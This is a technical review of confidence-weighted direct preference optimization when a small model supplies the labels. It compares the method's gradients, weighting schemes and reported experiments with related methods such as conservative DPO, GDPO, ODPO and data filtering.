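Between these extremes, weights have a lasting but weaker effect. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) retrained only the last layer of a network, which left fewer adjustable parameters than examples, but not negligibly few. Weights still worked, but they had to be larger than the textbook rule suggests. For a class that makes up 20% of the data, the textbook weight is 4, while their formula gives 7 when there is one parameter for every five examples.

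### How long CW-DPO trains

The strong models in the CW-PO experiments probably finish training while the weights still have a substantial effect. Afzali and colleagues train for five passes. With about 49,500 pairs from HH-RLHF, that is roughly 3,900 steps at 64 pairs per step, the batch size their settings imply for a single processor.

The strong model is trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. For a model with 7 billion parameters, these matrices usually contain millions of numbers, far more than there are pairs, so the strong model could probably memorise most of the labels eventually. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, is too weak here to have the effect that L2 regularisation had in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. With a learning rate of 0.000005 and weight decay of 0.05, it shrinks the added matrices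 by less than 0.1% over the run.

This makes the number of passes another hidden setting, like the scale of the weak model's scores. Longer training could reduce the difference between CW-DPO and ordinary DPO on the same labels, but results after five passes can't show how quickly that would happen.

Xu and colleagues also recommend larger weights for examples near the decision boundary, because those examples determine where the boundary ends up. In their experiments, this sped up training. CW-PO does the opposite and gives such pairs the smallest weights. The advice from Xu and colleagues suits data with reliable labels, where a hard example is informative. With a weak annotator, pairs near the boundary are also the most likely to be mislabelled.

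### Relative weights and the Adam optimizer

Most weights are well below 1, but this does little to make CW-DPO train more slowly than DPO, because Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and makes each step proportional to the first average divided by the square root of the second. If every pair has a weight of 0.1, the first average and the square root of the second both shrink tenfold, so the step stays almost the same.

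Afzali and colleagues train the strong models with AdamW, a version of Adam that treats weight decay separately, so the same reasoning applies. A pair's influence depends mainly on how its weight compares with the weights of other pairs. The cancellation is incomplete because the average of squared gradients covers many steps, so a batch with unusually low weights still has less influence than its neighbours. Many training programs also cap very large gradients, and lower weights make the cap apply less often.

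The eightfold difference between the initial pushes of CW-IPO and CW-DPO therefore matters much less than it seems. Adam also restores the step size if the weak model's scores are on a very small scale. C is then nearly proportional to the margin, so the result is close to the raw-margin weighting that Afzali and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Dividing each weight by the average weight in its batch would show whether any of CW-DPO's benefit comes from a smaller overall gradient. Every batch would then have an average weight of 1, and only the differences between examples would remain. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this method to weight whole training examples in a different setting.

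### Soft labels, geometric averages and offsets

Multiplying the loss by a weight is one of several ways to use the margin. If p = σ(m) is the weak model's probability that its label is right, then C = 2p − 1. With this notation, the alternatives are easy to compare by their gradients with respect to h.

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed, uses p as a soft label. It mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the reversed one:

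p · (−log σ(h)) + (1 − p) · (−log σ(−h))

The push on h is p − σ(h). It reaches zero when σ(h) = p, which happens at h = m, so the strong model learns to match the weak model's margin. If h exceeds m, the push becomes negative and lowers h.

In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO), Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) use the same loss with a separate target σ(γm) for each pair. Their margin m is a difference in ratings or votes, and they choose the scale γ by testing on held-out data. CW-PO depends on a similar scale, but the weak model's training determines its value.

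*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces each answer's probability with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities. For the chosen answer this is π(chosen)^p · π(rejected)^(1 − p), and for the rejected answer the exponents swap. Most of the terms cancel in the DPO formula, which leaves the loss of Geometric DPO (GDPO):

−log σ( (2p − 1) · h )

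The number 2p − 1 equals C, but GDPO puts it inside the sigmoid, so the push is C · (1 − σ(C · h)). GDPO can also be read as ordinary DPO with a smaller β for uncertain pairs.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) introduces ODPO, a version of DPO with the loss −log σ(h − Δ), where the offset Δ grows with the difference in quality between the answers. The push is 1 − σ(h − Δ), so with a larger offset the strong model must separate the two answers further before the push fades. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes ODPO and SimPO, a version of DPO without a reference model, as one loss with a target margin. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) presents another method with adaptive margins.

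If the weak model gives its label a probability of 0.7, the margin is 0.85 and C is 0.4. The table gives the push in this case at several values of h, with ODPO's offset set equal to the margin.

| Method | h = −2 | h = 0 | h = 0.85 | h = 2 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| CW-DPO | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
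| GDPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| ODPO | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

At p = 0.7, CW-DPO, conservative DPO and GDPO all start with a push of 0.20, and for any p they start with p − 0.5. They diverge once the strong model begins to learn. At h = 2, conservative DPO pushes back by 0.18 because the strong model's 88% confidence exceeds the weak model's 70%. CW-DPO still pushes forward by 0.05 and GDPO by 0.12. GDPO's push fades more slowly because its sigmoid takes 0.8 as its input instead of 2.

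When a label is uncertain, conservative DPO trains the strong model towards a mild preference and no further. CW-DPO pushes the model weakly towards a preference with no upper limit, and other pairs can easily outweigh that push. Conservative DPO is the better choice if the strong model should reproduce the annotator's probabilities, while CW-DPO makes more sense if one answer is better and the weak model often can't tell which.

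The methods also differ on a perfect tie (p = 0.5). CW-DPO and GDPO don't update on the pair, while conservative DPO trains the model to keep the two answers at the same relative probability as in the reference model. ODPO with no offset updates as strongly as ordinary DPO, so it gives no protection against random labels on close pairs.

### Removing bias and reducing variance

Robust DPO also uses the probability that a label is wrong, but it increases the initial push, whereas CW-DPO reduces it. At h = 0, robust DPO's push is 0.5/(1 − 2ε). If ε is the weak model's estimate of the error probability, 1 − p, then 1 − 2ε equals 2p − 1, which is C. Robust DPO therefore divides the initial push by C, while CW-DPO multiplies it by C.

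Suppose again that each label is right with probability 0.7. A push of size s then points towards the better answer 70% of the time and away from it 30% of the time, so the average push is 0.4s towards the better answer.

| Method | Size of initial push | Average towards the better answer | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.31 |
| CW-DPO | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

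With perfect labels, every DPO update would push towards the better answer with a strength of 0.50. Label noise reduces the average push to 0.20. Robust DPO restores it to exactly 0.50, which removes the bias, but its individual pushes are large and often in the wrong direction. CW-DPO's average is even further from 0.50 than plain DPO's, but its variance is about 39 times smaller than robust DPO's.

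The choice of weight makes no difference for a single pair, because multiplying a push by a constant scales its average and its spread equally. The average push is 0.44 times the typical spread in all three rows. The choice matters when a training step adds up pushes from pairs of different reliability. Dividing by C lets the least reliable pairs dominate the sum, while multiplying by C reduces their influence.

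CW-rDPO can combine the two methods because robust DPO normally uses one ε for the whole dataset. At ε = 0.1, every initial push grows by the same factor of 1.25, which Adam mostly cancels, and C still determines how the pushes differ between pairs. With a separate ε = 1 − p for each pair, robust DPO's division by 1 − 2ε would cancel the multiplication by C, and every pair would start with a push of 0.5, as in ordinary DPO.

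Weighting introduces a bias of its own, since a weighted average of gradients generally differs from the plain average even on perfect data. *PORT* (2026), which weights the preference loss separately for each word fragment, gives a general condition under which a small amount of weighting still reduces the total bias. The change it makes to the average gradient must oppose the bias already there. The formula for C doesn't guarantee that CW-PO's weights meet this condition, but they may on some datasets, for example if mislabelled pairs have small margins and share a common tendency, such as favouring long answers.

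### Earlier experiments with margins

Weighting preference pairs by a reward gap predates CW-PO. In *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (RDO), Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) multiplied the DPO loss by R^α, where R is the raw difference between two reward-model scores and α lies between 0 and 1. The gradient is the same as in CW-DPO, with R^α in place of C. They trained Alpaca-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR summaries.

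For DPO on HH-RLHF, they kept the human labels and took the weights from a reward model based on Alpaca-7B itself, so their method was not a form of weak supervision. When the reward model disagrees with the human label, R is negative. With α = 1, the pair would then train the strong model towards the rejected answer, and with α = 0.5 the weight is undefined. CW-PO avoids this problem by taking the label and the weight from the same scores.

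Three large language models compared answers to 300 test prompts by majority vote. The first two columns of figures give how often the model trained with weights won and lost.

| Base method and data | Weighted wins | Weighted loses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, HH-RLHF | 41.7% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| DPO, TL;DR | 49.7% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| RRHF, HH-RLHF | 79.0% | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| RRHF, TL;DR | 47.7% | 38.0% | 14.3% |

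The gains for DPO are small. On HH-RLHF there were about 125 wins against 112 losses, which could easily be chance. The large gain is for RRHF, an older method that ranks several answers to each prompt. In the HH-RLHF experiment, Alpaca-7B generated four of those answers itself. These four may have differed little in quality, which would give weighting more opportunity to help.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, weighting by the raw, uncapped margin did no visible harm to training, at least in a single pass with a low learning rate. On HH-RLHF, the average reward of DPO's answers was 0.210 without weights, 0.279 with α = 0.5 and 0.281 with α = 1. An annotator with much larger score gaps could still make training unstable.

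They had more success with joint scoring than Afzali and colleagues later did. Their difference model reads both answers together, and training penalises it when swapping the answers does not reverse the sign of its output. It agreed with human labels on 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 67.5% for a model that scores answers separately. DPO also produced better answers with the difference model's weights, winning 47.2% of comparisons and losing 40.2%. This supports the suspicion that inconsistent handling of the two answer orders hurt the joint scorer in the CW-PO experiment, although the difference model was also fourteen times larger than that scorer.

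The experiments with GDPO compared soft labels with geometric averaging directly. The training pairs in common preference datasets turned out to have mostly one-sided labels, with probabilities above 95%. To get more uncertain ones, the researchers paired preferred answers from those datasets with new answers from PaLM 2-L, a large Google model. They did the same with Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday plans such as the steps for going to see a film. PaLM 2-L then judged each pair in both orders, and the average of its two probabilities became p. The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a smaller model in the same family, and counted how often PaLM 2-L preferred its answers to PaLM 2-L's own:

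| Data | DPO | Conservative DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, without labels above 80% | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

GDPO beat DPO by two to three points on every dataset. Conservative DPO did much worse on the plans, and worst where the most confident labels were missing. On Plasma Plan, it beat GPT-4's answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 66.2% for DPO and 72.4% for GDPO. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the results, so these figures measure how well each method trained a model to match its preferences. They compare the losses fairly, but they are poor evidence of whether people would like the answers.

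*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* attributes the failure of soft labels to a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing text. Conservative DPO predicted preferences best of the three methods on average, but it wrote the worst plans. A toy problem with 100 possible actions shows how this can happen. The training data contained many low-reward actions, and conservative DPO learned preferences too mild to overcome their high initial probability, so the most likely action remained a poor one. DPO and GDPO shifted the probability to better actions. The experiments always generated the most likely text, so learning a correct but mild preference often did not change the output.

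The same paper's geometric version of IPO is closely related to CW-IPO. As written there, it multiplies the ordinary IPO loss by (2p − 1)², which is C². CW-PO also multiplies the loss by a weight, but this one falls faster for uncertain pairs. This weighting raised IPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L on all the datasets, by between 1.5 points (helpfulness) and 6.9 points (harmlessness). This is probably the best evidence from outside the CW-PO paper that such weights help, although the labels came from a large model instead of a weak one.

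MMPO had better results with soft labels. Kim and colleagues trained Gemma models on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and on readers' votes in SHP. GPT-4 then scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations:

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
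| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The differences are slight on UltraFeedback. On the noisier SHP data, ordinary DPO made the 7B model worse, while MMPO improved it. The scale γ may explain why soft labels worked here and failed in the Plasma Plan experiments. Tuning γ lets the targets for clear pairs come close to 1, where conservative DPO behaves much like DPO. The fixed labels in the Plasma Plan experiments lay mostly in the middle, so the strong model soon stopped learning from most of the data.

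Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using DPO and ODPO with many settings. They recorded how positive the reviews were and how far each model had moved from its starting point, and kept the runs that no other run beat on both measures. With 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, all of these runs came from ODPO, and with 7,500 pairs about two thirds did. A sentiment classifier supplied the labels and the margins and also scored the results, so the offsets contained almost no error. The result is therefore weak evidence for using offsets with a small annotator, whose largest margins can be mistakes. For a mistaken pair with a large margin, ODPO would require an even wider gap in the wrong direction, whereas C can never raise a pair's push above that of ordinary DPO.

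## Why pairs with small margins carry little signal

CW-PO makes sense only if pairs with small margins carry little signal. The basic argument that they do is that their labels are noisy. Suppose 100 pairs all bear on one habit, such as answering a question directly, and the weak model labels each one correctly with probability 0.55. On average, 55 labels push the strong model towards the habit and 45 push it away, so the net effect is that of 10 correct labels. If the probability were 0.95, the net effect would be that of 90.

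A label that is right with probability p has an average push 2p − 1 times that of a clean label. This factor equals C if the weak model is calibrated. Multiplying the loss by C then shrinks the average push again, to C² times that of a clean label.

| Probability that the label is right | Margin | Average push, unweighted | Average push, weighted by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
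| 95% | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The weight shrinks a signal that is already weak, but it also shrinks the noise from pushes with almost no consistent direction.

The argument depends on calibration. Afzali and colleagues call C well calibrated but derive only that it lies between 0 and 1, which any score can be rescaled to do. A rough check is to average OPT-125M's weights on HH-RLHF. The model agrees with people on 63.8% of the pairs, so the average should be about 0.28 if its probabilities match human choices. A much higher average would mean that its scores are overconfident.

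### The weight with the best signal-to-noise ratio

The same assumptions determine the best possible weight. Let every pair teach the same thing with a push of size 1, and let the labelling errors be independent. A pair with weight w then contributes wC on average, with a variance of w²(1 − C²). The ratio of signal to noise for a whole training step is

Σ wC / √( Σ w²(1 − C²) )

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives w = C / (1 − C²), up to a constant factor that applies to all pairs. Substituting C = tanh(m/2) turns this into

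w = sinh(m) / 2

where sinh(m) = (e^m − e^(−m)) / 2 is the hyperbolic sine.

| Margin m | C | sinh(m)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 37.1 |
| 9.9 | 1.00 | 4,983 |

The two weights differ greatly for large margins but are almost the same for small ones, so C weights uncertain pairs relative to one another about as well as any formula could.

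In practice, using C instead of the best weights lowers the signal-to-noise ratio only slightly. With one pair at 55% and one at 95%, the ratio is 0.92 for equal weights, 2.03 for C and 2.07 for the best weights. The 95% pair alone gives 2.06, so the 55% pair adds almost nothing here, and C gives it slightly too much weight. It takes about 420 pairs at 55% to match the ratio of a single pair at 95%.

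The exponential growth of the best weight would be dangerous with a real annotator. Suppose that in a batch of 64, 63 pairs have a margin of 1 and one has a margin of 9.9. The 63 pairs have a combined weight of 37, while the last one has a weight of almost 5,000, so a single wrong label could reverse the whole step. The formula assumes that the weak model's probability of 99.995% is accurate. If labels with a margin of 5 are right 80% of the time, instead of the 99.3% the weak model predicts, their best weight is 0.94, not 37. C gives them a weight of 0.99. The upper bound on C therefore protects against overconfidence as well as against the unstable training that Afzali and colleagues had in mind.

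The noise argument relies on the strong assumption that all pairs teach the same thing. It justifies small weights only where clearer pairs can teach what the small-margin pairs would. Suppose every pair about tax law has a small margin. Shrinking their weights by the same factor doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio within that topic, and it leaves the strong model with almost no training on tax law.

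### Where weak labels and human labels disagree

If the noise argument is right, a weak model's mistakes should fall mostly on pairs whose answers differ little in quality. Tao and Li checked this by splitting their weakly labelled pairs by whether OPT-125M agreed with the crowd workers. They scored the answers with the gold reward model. They also took 100 pairs from each group, asked GPT-4 ten times per pair which answer was better, and recorded how often it gave its more common verdict.

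| | Weak label matches human label | Weak label contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs | 60.6% | 39.4% |
| Gold reward, weak model's choice | 5.93 | 5.17 |
| Gold reward, other answer | 3.66 | 5.53 |
| Gap | 2.27 | −0.36 |
| GPT-4's consistency | 0.84 | 0.66 |

When the weak model and the crowd workers agreed, the answer they chose was usually much better than the other. When they disagreed, the two answers scored about the same on average, and the weak model's choice had the higher gold reward in 44.3% of cases.

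The average gap of −0.36 is weaker evidence than it looks, because large gaps in opposite directions also average out to nearly zero. The vegetable pair is one of these disagreements, and its gap is 3.57 in the weak model's favour. GPT-4's consistency is more convincing evidence, because its average majority share of 0.66 is close to the 0.62 that ten coin tosses give on average. In one such pair, a user asks why anyone would wear a life jacket while snorkelling underwater. One answer explains what a life jacket is for, and the other recommends wearing one until the user feels comfortable. GPT-4 chose each answer five times.

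Tao and Li also trained OPT-1.3B separately on the two groups. For comparison, they flipped a random 39.4% of the human labels and trained on the resulting labels in the same way. The table gives each model's gold reward.

| Training pairs | Weak model's labels | Human labels with random flips |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only pairs that match the human label | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only pairs that contradict it | 4.01 | 1.53 |

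Both sets of labels disagree with people equally often, but the random flips did far more harm. Training only on flipped labels left the model worse than it was without any fine-tuning (about 2.2), while training only on labels where the weak model disagreed with people improved it considerably. The weak model evidently mislabels pairs for which a wrong label does little harm.

This is a difficulty for CW-PO, though. Removing every disputed pair did not improve the model at all, so the disputed labels can't have hurt it much. If that holds generally, most of the benefit of weighting must come from something other than suppressing wrong labels. Afzali and colleagues did find that keeping only the most confident pairs helped, but those pairs also tend to have a wider gap in quality, which could be useful in itself.

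### Reward data sorted by margin

Tao and Li sorted pairs by agreement with people, not by margin. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured something closer to the quantity that CW-PO uses. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they averaged the ten score gaps between the human-chosen and human-rejected answers.

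This average, called preference strength, can be negative because people supplied the labels. It was below zero for about a quarter of the training pairs. In one pair with a strength of 0.0027, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of programme. Annotators have little basis for judging which is better.

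To test whether the strengths were meaningful, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, then sorted the pairs by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the strongest group, 54.4% of a group near zero and 16.4% of the lowest group. CW-PO takes its labels from the scores, so it would reverse the labels in the lowest group, which would then agree with GPT-4 about 84% of the time. Agreement therefore rises as the gap grows in either direction, which is consistent with the noise argument.

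They then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data, in order of strength:

- The lowest two tenths produced models that did worse than chance on validation pairs. Flipping the labels fixed this, so these pairs were mostly mislabelled.
- The next two tenths, with strengths around zero, produced models that were right about half the time.
- The remaining tenths produced much better models, although the strongest tenth was not the best of them.

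The tenths around zero correspond to the pairs with the smallest weights in CW-PO. A reward model trained only on these pairs learned nothing that it could apply to new pairs. This is the most direct evidence that small margins mean little signal, although a margin averaged over ten models is steadier than one from a single small annotator. The result for the strongest tenth is a reason not to rely too heavily on the largest margins either. Wang and colleagues suspect that the clearest pairs contain simple surface patterns, which a model can learn without learning much about quality.

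Anthropic's own researchers reportedly agreed with the crowd workers on only about 63% of pairs. OPT-125M therefore agrees with the crowd workers about as often as another person would.

In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) varied the ambiguity of comparisons in a simulation. They defined a true reward for two possible actions and trained a small network on 16,384 simulated comparisons. They replaced the true preference probability with a random one between 0.4 and 0.6 in 10% to 80% of the comparisons. As they changed more comparisons, the network lost more reward through wrong choices and the results varied more between runs.

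The replacement probabilities were unrelated to the true rewards, so on average these comparisons contained no signal. The simulation shows that near-random labels do harm when they replace good ones, but it doesn't show that natural near-ties with a slight preference in the right direction would do the same.

The theory in the same paper is more informative. Luo and colleagues describe the clarity of preferences with a number α between 0 and 1, where a higher α means that fewer prompts have nearly tied answers. If E is the squared error of the learned rewards, their bound on the lost reward is proportional to E^(1/(3 − 2α)). Ignoring constants, E = 0.001 gives 0.1 as α approaches 0 and 0.001 as α approaches 1. The bound is smaller for higher α because a model with imperfect scores still picks the best answer when it is clearly better. However, the bound depends on how clear the underlying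 preferences are, and down-weighting ambiguous pairs does not change that.

### Three causes of a small margin

A small margin shows only that the weak model scored the two answers similarly. There are at least three possible reasons for this, and they should be handled differently.

The two answers in a pair may be equally good, like the two questions about running. A wrong label then does no harm to quality, but training on the pair still pushes the strong model towards whatever happens to distinguish the chosen answer, such as its length or opening words, so giving the pair a small weight is clearly right.

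The two answers in a pair may also differ in a way the weak model can't detect. Suppose two fluent answers explain how to take a medicine and one gives a dangerous dose. A model with 125 million parameters may well score them the same, although the choice matters far more than in most pairs. This is the main objection to CW-PO, because it gives such pairs little weight when they may be the most instructive in the dataset.

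Finally, the texts may be nearly identical, for example two copies of a recipe with oven temperatures of 180 and 280 degrees. Their scores are then close because the texts are similar, even if the difference is important. Such pairs cause a further problem in DPO, because its loss depends only on how the two answers change relative to each other. If training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 1 and the rejected answer's by 3, then h rises to 1 at β = 0.5, and the loss falls just as if the chosen answer had become more likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, associate it with similar answers and suggest that small differences between them make the gradients unstable. C shrinks such an update but doesn't correct its direction.

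The margin alone can't separate these cases. Measuring text overlap would identify near-copies, but telling a true tie from a difference the weak model missed requires a better annotator.

### The case for hard pairs

Several groups have tested whether small-margin pairs help or hurt, mostly on data with labels from people or large models. Their results conflict.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on the hardest pairs. They scored each dataset with a Llama 3 model already trained on preferences, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected answer. They then used DPO to train a different 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs. The table gives the trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges its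 answers against those of a baseline model. Length control corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Data | Smallest gaps (10%) | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Much of the apparent benefit of using hard pairs arises because the other 90% of the data contributed little. Even a random tenth nearly matched or beat the full dataset, and hard pairs beat random ones by about one point. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models instead, the full dataset did slightly better overall on three of the four datasets. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions was 61% with the hardest tenth and 84% with all pairs.

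One of the two theoretical reasons given for choosing pairs with small gaps is that DPO's factor 1 − σ(h) is larger for them, so they cause larger updates. But h is computed from the model being trained, while the gaps come from another model, and all the factors are equal when training starts. A larger update also doesn't help if its direction is close to random.

The other reason to favour pairs with small margins is that entropy is highest when the preference probability is 50%, so learning the right answer would remove the most uncertainty. This is a good argument if someone reliable supplies the answer. In CW-PO, the label comes from the same uncertain scores, so it can't resolve the weak model's uncertainty.

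Another problem is that Qi and colleagues rank gaps by signed value, so a gap of −5 counts as smaller than a gap of 0.1. If the scoring model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, which is likely for an implicit reward, every selected pair has a negative gap, meaning that the scoring model contradicts the label, sometimes by a wide margin. CW-PO would reverse these labels and could give the pairs large weights.

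Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and measured the difficulty of each pair in the other half by its loss. The loss rises as the signed gap falls, so this is nearly the same ranking that Qi and colleagues used, but Gao and colleagues kept the easy pairs. Adding the difficult pairs led to worse results across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

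They doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help. However, flipping helps only if most of the labels are wrong. Labels that are right 50% of the time are still right 50% of the time after flipping, so the result is compatible with noise.

Gao and colleagues' experiment with model size is better evidence that hard pairs contain something useful. Training on the easiest 64% of pairs worked best for a model with 3 billion parameters, and the easiest 81% worked best for one with 14 billion. If the hard pairs were pure noise, a larger model shouldn't benefit from them. The larger model may simply tolerate noise better, but the researchers' explanation, that larger models can learn distinctions that smaller ones can't, seems at least as plausible.

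Neither approach transfers reliably. Pang and colleagues tested Gao and colleagues' method on AlpacaEval 2. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 8.9%, slightly below ordinary DPO at 9.4%. With the instruction-tuned version, it scored 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO.

### Training on hard pairs with a different loss

Pang and colleagues measure a pair's difficulty by the difference between the ratings that a large language model gave to its two answers. In a first experiment with 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, DPO worked best on the pairs with the largest differences and worst on those with the smallest, which is consistent with the noise argument.

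Their method, MixDPO, starts with DPO on the easier pairs, ordered from large differences to small. For pairs below a threshold, it switches to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer and ignores the rejected one. This avoids likelihood displacement, because the loss falls only if the chosen answer becomes more likely. They tried three thresholds on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Pairs used for fine-tuning | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
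|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, difference below 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, difference below 1 | 18,653 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, difference below 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

With the lowest threshold, MixDPO clearly beat DPO on this test, and Pang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the hard pairs also beat discarding them. But on Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, the same model scored 16.6% and DPO scored 20.4%. Higher thresholds removed the benefit, and with half of the data in the fine-tuning stage, the length-controlled win rate was about the same as before preference training. At most, these results show that the hardest tenth of the data is useful for fine-tuning instead of preference training.

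They also fit the noise argument better than the paper's title suggests. Fine-tuning only requires the chosen answer to be good, not better than the other one, so if two good answers are nearly tied, either will do. The text of a small-margin pair can therefore be valuable even if its label is not. CW-PO already benefits from this to some extent, since the strong model's fine-tuning stage includes every chosen answer at full weight. The main difference is that CW-PO fine-tunes before preference training, while MixDPO does so afterward.

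### An uncertain annotator or an uncertain strong model

Much of the dispute comes from using "hard" in two senses. A pair can be hard for the annotator to label, which makes its label unreliable, or hard for the model being trained, which can then learn something from it.

We can measure the information in a label in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a model gives one response a 55% chance of being better, a label from a person who is right 95% of the time supplies about 0.71 bits. If the model is already 95% sure, the same person's label supplies only 0.17 bits. A reliable annotator's labels are therefore most informative on the pairs the model is least sure about.

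When the weak model supplies the labels, the order reverses, and pairs with small margins carry less signal than pairs with large ones. For a strong model with no initial preference between the two responses, a label that is right 55% of the time supplies 0.007 bits, and one that is right 95% of the time supplies 0.71. Qi and colleagues' setting is closer to having a reliable outside annotator, whereas in CW-PO the annotator labels pairs that are hard for it.

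*Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024), an early paper on the subject, treats a small gap between two reward-model scores as a sign that DPO will learn poorly from a pair, and removes such pairs from DPO training. It does not distinguish the reward model's preference from the preference that the model in training already has. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) compares the two in a measure called alignment potential. A pair rates highly if the reward model's preference is strong and that of the model in training is weak.

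CW-DPO has a similar effect without a separate measure. It scales each pair's gradient by both C and 1 − σ(h), so it still concentrates on pairs that are hard for the strong model, provided that the weak model scores them with a large margin.

A model trained with margin weights can't learn from a difference that only a better annotator would notice. How much this matters depends on how many small-margin pairs contain such differences, which a fairly simple experiment could measure. Researchers could take the pairs with the lowest weights, have people or a much stronger model relabel them, and train on them at full weight, with a control group of the same size that keeps the weak labels. If the new labels helped considerably, it would make sense to spend part of the human labelling budget on pairs that the weak model can't decide, instead of choosing all 30% at random.

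## Weighting compared with filtering

The simplest way to use a margin is to drop every pair below a threshold and count the rest equally, which amounts to giving each pair a weight of 0 or 1. CW-PO instead uses a weight, C, that rises smoothly with the margin. With a threshold of 1, a filter gives pairs with margins of 1.01 and 0.99 weights of 1 and 0, while C gives them weights of 0.47 and 0.46.

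Suppose the weak model scores five pairs, with margins of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. The table gives each pair's share of the total weight under equal weighting, under C, and under a filter that keeps the top 40%.

| Margin | Equal weights | Weighted by C | Top-40% filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 39% | 50% |

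The two clearest pairs hold 40% of the weight in ordinary DPO, 68% under C and 100% under the filter. The price of this concentration is that the strong model learns from fewer examples. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw²

This is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be as noisy as the weighted average, assuming all examples are equally noisy. It is 5 for equal weights, about 3.6 for C and 2 for the filter.

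On a real dataset, the effective sample size under C depends on how the weights are spread. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would be 75% of the number of pairs, or about 37,000 of the 49,500 weakly labelled pairs in HH-RLHF. A filter that keeps the top 30% leaves 14,850. With the same even spread, the top 30% would hold 51% of the total weight under C, so CW-DPO would give more weight to the pairs the filter keeps but would also train on the rest.

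Pairs with small margins tend to have noisier labels, so both weighting and filtering should improve the signal-to-noise ratio of a training step. For the five pairs, the formula from the previous section gives the ratios below. The last column assumes that the weak model is overconfident and that its label on the pair with a margin of 5 has an 80% chance of being right instead of 99.3%.

| Weights | Accurate probabilities | Overconfident at margin 5 |
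|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.44 | 1.12 |
| C | 2.59 | 1.39 |
| Filter, top two pairs | 2.62 | 1.32 |
| Filter, top pair only | 6.05 | 0.75 |

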